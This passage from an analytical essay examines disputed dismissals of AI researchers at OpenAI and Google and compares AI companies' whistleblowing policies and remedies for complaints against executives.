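OpenAI had previously dismissed safety researchers after a leak inquiry. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what either had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly unprepared to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors. He says human resources then gave him a formal warning for doing so, and that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being dismissed rather than warned again.

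The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that Aschenbrenner had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says he had checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often shared such drafts. He also says that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

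If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the breach was minor and the company told him that an earlier complaint had made the penalty harsher. That would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation, but it rests on his memory of a conversation, and OpenAI disputes the link. Izmailov's dismissal counts slightly in the company's favour, because there is no public sign that he had complained to the board. His dismissal could also fit a factional motive. Silicon described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, and Aschenbrenner says a company lawyer asked about his team's loyalty and what he had done while the board was removing Altman.

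OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner which document and which line he had to defend. Thezvi observes that this made OpenAI look worse and suggests that it may have affected how the company handled the later dismissals. A company can avoid ridicule for a weak reason by giving no details, though that leaves people guessing.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of the email were inconsistent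 with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and reached reviewers only a day before its deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, answered that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If other researchers had the same experience, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard. That would support her account, but it would not show whether managers objected to her criticism of the company or to the paper's conclusions.

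Mitchell then started looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021, Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination. Google locked her account, saying its systems had detected that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February. It said she had repeatedly broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential business documents and colleagues' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

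Google gave a much more specific reason than OpenAI did in 2026, and if it described the copying accurately, the breach was serious. But Google never published a list of the files or said who had received them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mitchell took mostly evidence about Gebru or a great deal of unrelated material. Sending a narrow set of messages to her lawyer would be very different from sending thousands of business files to friends.

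### Telling a pretext from a breach

A good written reason for a dismissal identifies the rule, the act and the evidence, and is dated before the dismissal so that the company cannot invent a better reason later. OpenAI's public statements in 2026 do not clearly contradict one another, but they are so general that almost any later explanation would fit them.

OpenAI interviewed other people in the leak inquiry, and their treatment would be a useful comparison. The researchers' case would be much stronger if one of those people had also discussed work on Signal, had never criticised the company and received only a warning. The comparison has to be with people who had similar outside contacts. Safety critics talk to outside safety researchers more than most staff do, and these three had campaigned about the design that leaked, so even a fair investigator would have looked at them early.

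The timing fits both accounts. The three had criticised OpenAI for months and kept their jobs until soon after the leak inquiry, which supports the company's account. The dismissals also came soon after Altman's pledge on outside assessors, while Balesni was asking colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over it, which supports the other account. But people who object every week will have objected recently whenever they are dismissed.

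It matters who decided on a dismissal and what they knew. A manager who has just lost an argument with an employee has a motive to dismiss them that a distant compliance officer lacks. Korbak has said who told him of his dismissal, but that person may not have made the decision. In Mitchell's case, Google says an automated system detected the copying. If so, the inquiry probably did not start because a manager wanted to get rid of her. People still chose the penalty, however.

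OpenAI could allow an independent review of the evidence without publishing secrets. An outside lawyer acceptable to both sides could read the company's file, interview the three researchers, and report whether each breach happened and whether other staff had received the same penalty. No such review is public for any of these dismissals. Google investigated how it had handled Gebru's departure but kept the findings private.

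On the public evidence, Google's case that Mitchell committed a real breach is the strongest, and OpenAI's case against Aschenbrenner looks weak if his account of the document is right. The 2026 dismissals cannot be classified without the missing records.

### Evidence the accuser may not take

Mitchell's search shows a problem that anyone accusing a senior colleague may face. The proof is often in emails, chat logs and test results that belong to the company, and copying them may give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss the employee. But an employee who doesn't copy them can lose access within minutes, as Korbak did, and then has only memory to counter an executive's denial.

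American courts give only limited protection to employees who take documents as evidence. In 1996 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a man who had searched his supervisor's office, copied confidential personnel papers and shown them to a colleague. New Jersey's highest court was more flexible in 2010, when it restored a jury verdict for a personnel executive who had copied more than 1,800 pages for her discrimination claim. It told judges to weigh how an employee obtained a document, whom they showed it to and why they needed it. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret claims, but not necessarily from dismissal, if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

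Identifying a record is usually safer than taking it. In the invented case of the failed cyberattack test, the engineer could tell the compliance department in writing which log to read, who can open it and when the test ran. A lawyer could ask the company to preserve the log, and a court could later punish the company for destroying it. Devin Kim's report to xAI's legal department has a similar advantage, because his lawyers can demand the company's copy if the case reaches the exchange of evidence.

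Showing a record to someone inside the company who is authorized to see it is also less risky than sending it outside. Murati gave her screenshots first to Sutskever, a colleague who was also a director. But this works only for people who have already seen the evidence. Mitchell was searching for examples she did not yet have. An employee in that position can only describe the suspected pattern and ask an investigator to run the search.

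## Google: the dispute over a chip-design paper

Satrajit Chatterjee's job as a senior engineering manager at Google included testing the work of his colleagues Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie. He came to believe that they were overstating how well their AI system could lay out computer chips, and he told managers that this might be fraud. Goldie said he was harassing them both. Google dismissed him in March 2022. Researchers have since tested the system many times, but no independent body has published a finding on whether there was fraud or harassment.

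### What the *Nature* paper claimed

Part of designing a chip is deciding where its components go. The largest are rectangular blocks called macros, such as banks of memory, and many tiny components have to fit around them. Macros must not overlap, and the wires should be short, because long wires tend to slow a chip and waste power. The best place for each macro depends on where the others are, and there are too many possible arrangements to check one by one.

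Mirhoseini, Goldie and their colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. Their program placed the macros one at a time on a coarse grid. Other software then placed the small components, and the program received a score based on estimated wire length, crowding and congestion. They could also train it on other designs first, which is known as pre-training.

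They published the work in *Nature* in June 2021, with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, among the co-authors. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) quotes their claim that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Their main results covered five blocks from Google's AI chips. They also reported that the method beat RePlAce, a program from the University of California, San Diego, and simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that repeatedly moves and swaps pieces and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

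### What Chatterjee's team found

Chatterjee had a doctorate in computer science and had worked at Intel. Google asked him to find out whether it could sell or license the method, according to Wakabayashi and Metz (2022), in *AI meets human challenges*. Most of what is public about the internal dispute comes from Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). Unlike Devin Kim's complaint against xAI, it is sworn, but Chatterjee makes many of his claims about other people's motives "upon information and belief", meaning he believes them but doesn't know them firsthand.

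In mid-2020 Chatterjee's team reported that commercial software was competitive with Google's method. In one comparison, Google's method came first on 13 of 20 blocks. He objected that the 13 wins came from eight different variants, which the developers had adjusted to suit particular blocks, while the commercial tools ran on default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs had failed, and the developers had counted the failures as losses.

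Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, describe what appears to be the same study. They say their method beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, with the rest tied, and that the engineers who ranked the layouts did not know which method had produced them. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the results but disagree about whether the comparison was fair. Blind ranking prevented favouritism among the engineers, but it would not have corrected for a badly installed tool.

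The results mattered commercially because Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal, potentially worth $120 million, with a chip-software firm that Chatterjee calls Company S. In September 2020 Chatterjee's manager, Anand Babu, wanted to tell the firm that Google's method was not better in every case. Goldie preferred to say that it compared favourably overall and that Google did not want to turn it into a product. She wrote that Company S would then assume the advantage was modest.

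Chatterjee cites this email as proof that the researchers knowingly withheld information to win the deal. The email does show that Goldie preferred a hint to a plain statement. But someone trying to trick a customer with a supposed breakthrough would be unlikely to want the customer to conclude that it wasn't very impressive.

### Each side complains about the other

In November 2020 Chatterjee sent a memo to six senior colleagues. He wrote that the project's core claim was "simply not true", that Goldie and Mirhoseini had responded to criticism with "extreme hostility", and that Dean's support for the project made others afraid to speak. He said his team had decided not to allege wrongdoing or request a misconduct investigation, partly because of the risk of a leak. In the emails that followed, however, he wrote of "potential fraud".

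Quoc Le, who supervised the two researchers, accused Chatterjee of undermining the project. Another manager, Samy Bengio, accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Eli Collins, a vice president, saw neither cheating nor bullying. He thought the researchers were excited about early results and had plenty of incentives to hype them, and that Chatterjee was a sceptic with a rational worry about overselling to a partner.

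Collins's reading was sensible, but Google did not stick to it. In February 2021 Google's human resources staff contacted Chatterjee about a complaint. He believed it came from Goldie, Mirhoseini or both, and called it a "bad faith complaint". In April Collins himself gave Chatterjee a written warning, which cited his "unprofessional tone and manner" and "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered Chatterjee's performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year.

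According to the warning, Chatterjee called the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. He says the investigators never interviewed the person who supposedly heard him and never asked what his fraud concerns were based on. Courtney Laster, who handled the inquiry, swore in a declaration that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues quote her declaration in their defence, but Chatterjee swears he never said he lacked evidence. Notes from the interview would be more reliable than either person's memory.

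Google could discipline an employee for insulting colleagues without deciding who was right about chips, but judging Chatterjee's fraud claims "uncredible" required someone to examine the science. By Chatterjee's account, a study meant to reconcile the two teams had found the month before that simulated annealing matched the new method on most blocks and beat it on crowded ones. A member of Goldie and Mirhoseini's team reproduced the result. This gave Chatterjee good reason to doubt the project's claims, although it was not evidence that anyone had lied.

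### The rebuttal and the dismissal

After the *Nature* paper appeared, Chatterjee emailed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and suggested that Dean step back from the matter because of a conflict of interest. He and five co-authors, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, also wrote a rebuttal, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement".

They reported that RePlAce achieved 26 per cent better wire length than reinforcement learning while using about 100,000 times less computation. Six hours of simulated annealing, they reported, also beat six hours of reinforcement learning that followed 48 hours of practice. They argued that the *Nature* authors had made both older methods look weak by setting them up poorly.

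Google gave the draft to a committee chaired by Jon Orwant, who reported up to Dean. Orwant later swore that the committee had found the draft's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for their method than the draft had reported. The committee may well have been right about the draft, but a subordinate of one of the *Nature* authors should not have led it.

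Chatterjee says Orwant told him that the committee would not consider whether the authors had behaved improperly, and that he should raise this with human resources. If this and his account of the 2021 inquiry are both accurate, human resources did not examine the science, the committee did not examine anyone's conduct, and nobody at Google properly investigated his allegation.

Chatterjee says that on 23 March 2022 the committee refused publication and he announced that he would go to Pichai and the board. His complaint dates his dismissal to 23 May, which must be wrong, because he had already sued by then. If he meant March, Google dismissed him the same day. The company told the *New York Times* that he had been "terminated with cause" but declined to tell Reuters the cause, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022).

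Goldie told the *Times* that Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019 and that she and Mirhoseini had declined. She said he could not substantiate his later criticisms and had waged "a campaign of misinformation against me and Azalia for over two years now". Chatterjee's lawyer, Laurie Burgess, denied that he had harassed them and accused some of the paper's authors of defaming him to shut down scientific discussion. Dean did not respond to the newspaper but later joined Goldie and Mirhoseini in denying any misconduct.

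Google argued in court that the case was merely "a disagreement between scientists". In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively rejected that argument and let the retaliation claims continue, reasoning that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a case. Google had already won dismissal of other claims. No public verdict or settlement is known to have followed.

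### What later tests could settle

The best-known outside test came from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Andrew Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written an accompanying commentary, which he later retracted. He was also a senior author of RePlAce, so he had a professional interest in the comparison. His team rebuilt parts that were missing from the code Google had released in January 2022. In tests published in 2023, simulated annealing, commercial software and a human designer generally did better than Google's method.

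Goldie and colleagues objected that this was not their method, because the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, used one-twentieth as many experience-gathering processes, and stopped training early on at least four designs. The team had also tested older kinds of chip. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Markov answered that Google had said in its instructions that pre-training was unnecessary to reproduce the results, and had not shared a pre-trained model at the time. He also wrote that longer training did not change the overall comparison.

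Google released a pre-trained model in 2024, which made the main objection testable. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* includes results with and without it. These figures are for BlackParrot, an open-source processor, built with an older manufacturing process. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Wire length (first row = 100) | Total timing violations (nanoseconds) | Run time |
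|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no practice | 100 | 1,203 | 57 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, Google's pre-trained model | 69 | 1,486 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 61 | 3,013 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software | 48 | 356 | 20 minutes |

On this design, Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters, since it shortened the wires by almost a third. Their method also had about half the timing violations of simulated annealing. But commercial software beat it on both measures in a tiny fraction of the time. This is strong evidence against any general claim that the method was the best available, but weaker evidence about Google's newest chips, which have much smaller components and different wiring problems.

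Nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment in the *Nature* paper, because Google has not released the chip blocks. The authors point instead to their method's use in real products, including 25 layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips. Chip engineers would be unlikely to accept bad layouts just to support a research paper, though Markov suggests that Google may have used the method on parts that don't limit a chip's speed. Even if every layout was good, other software might have produced better ones.

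Besides criticising the results, Markov alleged cherry-picking, misreporting and probable contamination of the test data. He also wrote that Goldie and colleagues had withheld an important step. Their software had used component positions from commercial tools when it grouped small components, and in the San Diego tests this improved key measures by 7 to 10 per cent. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. They say the step was minor, and that removing it from one of their own designs made no difference. If so, leaving it out looks like careless reporting, a real fault but a much less serious one than fraud.

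Goldie and colleagues say that Markov also presented "Stronger Baselines" as separate evidence without disclosing that he had co-written it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They say he acknowledged his authorship on LinkedIn and later deleted the post. He should have disclosed his authorship and his employer in the article. Readers who thought he was an outsider would have counted his judgement as extra support for a paper that was partly his own. The San Diego team ran its own tests, however. Goldie and colleagues object that outsiders cannot repeat the main ones, because some of the chip designs are proprietary and the team did not share files needed for the others.

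*Nature* warned readers in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors, who quote an editor as telling them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum mostly repeated old arguments and added one more secret chip block. The journal's decision supports the authors' case that the paper should stand, but neither it nor further chip experiments will settle what Goldie and Mirhoseini believed in 2020 or how Chatterjee treated them.

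### Ryan Beiermeister

There is even less public evidence about a case at OpenAI. The company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Currency carried in part. "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," she said.

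Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Altman had announced the previous October. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions. TechSpot reports that the male colleague had accused her of discrimination and that the decision was not about any issues she had raised.

She objected to the product on safety grounds, while he reported a named person for misconduct. OpenAI had to take his complaint seriously even though she was a critic, since he was also entitled to protection from retaliation. As with the three researchers dismissed that October, even a real breach could have served as a pretext. The investigators' findings, the date of his complaint and the penalties in similar cases are not public.

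### Judging a claim apart from its motive

Nearly everyone in the chip dispute had something to gain. If Goldie is right about 2019, Chatterjee may have resented losing the chance to run the project. Goldie and Mirhoseini had their reputations to protect, and Google had a deal to close. These interests don't make anyone's claims false, and dismissing every witness who had one would have left an investigator with almost nobody who understood the work.

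A better method is to split the accusation into parts and ask what would prove each one wrong. An engineer with no stake in the answer could test whether simulated annealing beats the new method on a particular block, without knowing who asked. Records could be checked to see whether Dean, Goldie and their co-authors knew about unfavourable results. Chatterjee says he emailed such results to Dean, Goldie and others on 13 October 2020, the month before the paper went to *Nature*, and the company's mail server would show whether he did.

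It is much harder to establish whether the authors left those results out to deceive readers. They may have thought that his team had run the tests badly. The best evidence would be what they wrote to one another at the time about why they were leaving the results out.

Motive matters more when a claim depends on the accuser's word. Chatterjee says a member of the project told him in early 2020 that simulated annealing was winning and that the lead researchers did not want to admit it. An investigator should interview that person, whatever they think of Chatterjee. The same applies to tactics. Sutskever waited for a board that was less friendly to Altman, which is a reason to check his evidence carefully but has no bearing on whether Altman lied.

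The complaint against Chatterjee needs its own investigation, preferably by someone else, because he could have been right about the experiments and still have mistreated two colleagues. Criticising the same result for two years is normal in science, but telling colleagues for two years, without evidence, that two researchers are frauds could well be harassment. An investigator would need to know what he said about the two researchers, to whom and how often, and whether he repeated claims after seeing good evidence against them.

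Google should also have investigated Chatterjee's fraud claims before punishing him for making them, because its case against him rested partly on those claims being baseless.

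## How company reporting policies handle a complaint about a person

Satrajit Chatterjee says that neither of two inquiries at Google covered his fraud allegation. Something similar could happen at OpenAI, which has separate procedures for misconduct reports and safety concerns. An accusation that somebody misled a safety committee could go through either one.

### One accusation, two procedures

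Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tests whether new models help people carry out cyberattacks, and one test crashes halfway through. The engineer later reads in meeting minutes that a vice-president told the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the risks of new models, that the test was complete.

If the engineer reports the vice-president for misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Someone then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case, usually to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. OpenAI does not state who makes this check or what counts as a conflict. An investigator who works under the vice-president would have a conflict, but the check might miss an investigator whose own manager badly wants the launch to go ahead.

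The investigator collects documents and interviews people. In this case that probably means reading the test log and the vice-president's messages from before the meeting, and asking the committee members what they remember of it. The investigator then decides whether anyone broke a law or a company policy. OpenAI counts a breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, so if the vice-president had misread a dashboard, the investigator could properly close the case without finding misconduct. OpenAI does not state that anyone would then tell the committee that the test never finished.

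Before a case closes at OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and takes them to a manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. If the complaint is about a vice-president, that manager could be the chief executive. OpenAI does not explain what happens if the manager rejects the findings.

An engineer who accuses a vice-president of misreporting a test should get an update from OpenAI within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances, and a message when the case is over. Privacy and legal limits may mean that message says little more than that the matter is resolved. In some cases, such as complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment or a hostile workplace, OpenAI may also contact the complainant 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they have suffered retaliation. The engineer may need that follow-up just as much.

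If the engineer instead files a safety concern, the unfinished test may get attention sooner. Compliance reviews the concern with experts in the subject and can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could then learn that a result is missing and delay the launch. But OpenAI mentions no conflict-of-interest check in this procedure, and the experts who best understand the test may work for the vice-president. The procedure doesn't require anyone to ask why the vice-president made the statement, and Compliance could reasonably end its review once the test has run. Compliance will tell the engineer when the review ends, but OpenAI sets no deadline and warns that some staff will not be completely satisfied.

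The choice also affects when the vice-president finds out. In a misconduct case, the vice-president would normally find out when the investigator asks for an interview. In a safety review, the vice-president could find out almost immediately, because he or she may be one of the decision-makers Compliance consults.

The engineer could ask for both procedures in one report. Correcting the committee's information is urgent, but finding out what the vice-president knew takes time and requires hearing their side. OpenAI's policy has no step for a report that needs both procedures, although Compliance oversees both and could run them together.

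The engineer also has to be careful with the evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include taking company documents outside its IT system, unless the law protects this, and using unapproved communication channels. An engineer who emails the log home could therefore be investigated separately. OpenAI's complaints about the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 included their use of Signal.

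### When the accused runs the company or the complaints system

OpenAI's policy has no separate route for a complaint about the chief executive, the head of legal or Compliance itself. Staff can choose whom to tell about misconduct, so they can take a complaint about the head of legal to Compliance, or one about Compliance to Legal. But the anonymous Integrity Line doesn't help with a complaint about Compliance, because Compliance manages it. AIWI found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives.

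A complaint about the chief executive is harder to bring to someone independent. OpenAI suggests reporting to managers and staff departments, all of which ultimately answer to the chief executive. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of a serious allegation, but does not promise to do so when the allegation concerns an executive.

OpenAI described a stronger system in its 2025 response to a Future of Life Institute survey. It said staff could submit reports to a board member or board committee, and its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. None of this is in the January 2026 policy, though the arrangements may still exist. OpenAI presents the policy's list of recipients only as examples, so writing to a director would not obviously break a rule. But Leopold Aschenbrenner says human resources warned him for sending directors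 a memo about security, and that allegation gives staff good reason to want the permission in writing.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. Reports about Kaplan go to Anthropic's president instead.

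Naming an alternative recipient improves on OpenAI's policy, but it works less well for a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kaplan co-founded the company with Amodei, and the president is Amodei's sister, Daniela. Either might handle such a complaint honestly, but an accuser could hardly count on it. Anthropic has an outside body with real power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. However, Anthropic does not list the trust among its three main channels for staff with safety concerns.

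Those channels are an emergency response system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous line for RSP breaches. The invented complaint about the vice-president fits none of them well. It isn't an emergency, and a forum for suggestions is a poor place to accuse someone of misleading a committee. The complaint may also fall outside the RSP. In July 2026, Anthropic described the RSP's thresholds as covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Cyberattacks were covered by a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to comply with California law and other regulations. If the vice-president had misreported a bioweapons test, the anonymous line would fit much better.

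Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published, so AIWI's readers could learn little about the rest of its reporting system. Employees can presumably read those policies to find the right reporting channel, but outsiders cannot tell whether someone who complains about a cyberattack test gets the same protection as someone who complains about a bioweapons test.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

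In January 2026, AIWI noted that these three companies had still not published their whistleblowing policies, and none of them is known to have done so since.

Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The code lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation, but the institute did not accept it as a public whistleblowing policy. Google appears to have made the firmest promises about timing in the survey: to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give updates within 30 and reach a final outcome within 90, with a right to go to regulators if Google missed a deadline.

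Meta's code of conduct refers staff to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", which the public cannot access. The code describes reporting channels, investigations and a ban on retaliation, and Meta links to its reporting line. Yuet-Peng Cheong alleges that a manager at Meta went straight to the supervisor she had complained about, although company policy required him to go to human resources. Outsiders cannot check that requirement without access to the policy.

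xAI told the institute that it had a non-public policy overseen by its compliance and legal department. Staff could report to that department, human resources, a manager or a public authority. xAI did not list a director or an independent third party. It said that it set no deadlines and that the policy specified no particular forms of retaliation. Devin Kim says that Jimmy Ba received a copy of his August 2025 report to the legal department. On xAI's own description, Kim had few recipients inside the company who were clearly out of Ba's reach, although he did take his findings to Elon Musk.

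### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. It grouped the criteria into reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system and AI safety, then averaged the five group scores. It based the scores on the companies' published material and survey answers.

| Developer | Overall score | Investigations | Separate route for complaints about executives | Known policy change since |
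|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 3 | 10 | None |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 2 | 5 | Longer policy, January 2026 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 1 | 7 | Partial policy published, December 2025 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 1 | 5 | None |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The three Chinese companies in the comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored between 0 and 0.5. All eight companies scored zero on allowing appeals against an investigation's result, measuring how well the system works, and monitoring retaliation for at least a year after a case.

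The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. Google came first with a policy that outsiders couldn't read, so its score depends partly on its own description of that policy. Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the survey, according to Fortune (2025), so its low score may partly reflect the lack of a response. In the Future of Life Institute's full *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers placed both Meta and xAI well behind the leaders and counted whistleblowing policies among their major gaps.

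The scores are also out of date for OpenAI. It had told the institute that it set no deadlines, but it now promises an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days in misconduct cases, which should raise its score for investigations. It still offers no appeal, and its check for retaliation comes far short of a year. AIWI preliminarily judged that the new policy significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations about the old one.

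A newer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), includes evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded companies on governance and accountability, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Meta answered the survey this time, and the report calls its policy scores "reasonable" but adds that Meta undermines them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Considering Meta's conduct usefully corrects the 2025 method, which rewarded a company for what it had written or claimed, whether or not it acted accordingly.

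The scoring criteria and the campaigners' advice contain little about the accused. One of the 29 criteria requires a company to protect the identities of people mentioned in a report. None covers whether the accused learns of the allegation or can answer it before a decision, so a company could get full marks even if it punished people without hearing their side.

### Secrecy and the campaign for publication

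In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which more than 35 people and organisations have joined. It asks AI developers to publish first their whistleblowing policies, and then figures on how staff use the system and what happens to their reports. AIWI rates companies on this openness, but notes that a published policy may still be bad.

Companies have several reasons for confidentiality. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids except in legally protected disclosures. It cited the importance of its technology to US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported California's 2025 law. Executives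 also fear that their companies could become unmanageable, and Transformer's reporter considers that fear justified.

These are decent reasons for protecting a model's design or the names in a case file, but not for hiding the address where staff should send complaints. OpenAI published 13 pages of procedure, apparently without revealing anything about its models. A company that still worries about critics seizing on a clumsy sentence in its policy could let an independent lawyer read the policy and publish an assessment. This would tell outsiders less than the policy itself, but it would be better than nothing.

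AIWI reports that in 75 per cent of successful whistleblower cases at the SEC in 2021, the person had complained internally first, and that people who had done so make up 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. These figures, like the similar one from Kohn and colleagues, are a good reason to ask whether internal channels are safe, but they don't measure how dangerous those channels are.

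The campaigners also argue that publication benefits companies, because staff who know about an internal route are less likely to start with a journalist. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press. This is useful, but a reporter rarely meets the people whose complaints the company resolved.

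It is hard to tell how much the campaign has achieved. OpenAI adopted many of AIWI's suggestions but said it was already revising its policy when it received them. Anthropic published its policy without an obvious scandal forcing it to. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter.

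### Remedies

**Access to independent directors** matters most when the accused is an executive or helps to run the complaints system. US law requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. A developer could extend this channel to safety complaints and automatically send any report that names the chief executive, the legal head or Compliance to a non-executive director. Most other complaints don't need this, and a board that received all of them would probably start to skim. Independent directors can also handle a complaint badly, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman without a full inquiry.

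**Internal auditors** could check the vice-president's claim without exposing the engineer. They examine whether a company's procedures work, and normally report to the board as well as to management. For the last ten launches, they could compare every test that the Safety Advisory Group believed complete with the original logs. They would find the unfinished test, and the vice-president would have no particular reason to suspect that anyone had complained. The auditors would need technical skill and access to records that the people under review cannot alter. They could establish that the committee received a false statement, but somebody else would have to find out whether the vice-president had lied.

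**Outside investigators** are worth their cost when nobody inside the company can safely question the accused. WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal shows why the terms of an investigation matter, because the public saw only OpenAI's summary. Directors who hire investigators should ask them in advance to answer each specific allegation, and should decide who will see the answers and whether the company will later claim legal privilege to keep them secret. AIWI points out that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege over its investigations, which could deprive an employee of evidence in a retaliation case.

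In September 2026, OpenAI and other developers promised in a voluntary White House accord to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, and two co-authors doubt that such promises are enough, arguing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that under voluntary self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after it signed, which gives the argument some force, even though OpenAI says they had broken its rules. An outside evaluator of models would also need explicit authority to investigate a named executive, because that is a very different job from measuring what a model can do.

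**Written findings** would have helped nearly everyone in the cases so far. One page per allegation would usually be enough to set out the claim, the evidence, the accused's answer and the conclusion, which could be that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The accused should get the whole page, and the accuser should get at least the conclusion. In the invented case, the accuser should also learn whether the test has now run. Lawyers may object that the other side could obtain these pages in a lawsuit. That is a real drawback, but a company that investigated properly would often want a judge to see them.

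**Published case counts** could show whether people use a system and what happens when they do. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and complainants' satisfaction. It thinks a high share of anonymous reports can indicate a lack of trust. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its RSP reporting policy, including through outside reviews, and has informally given METR some figures. No major AI developer is known to publish such figures regularly.

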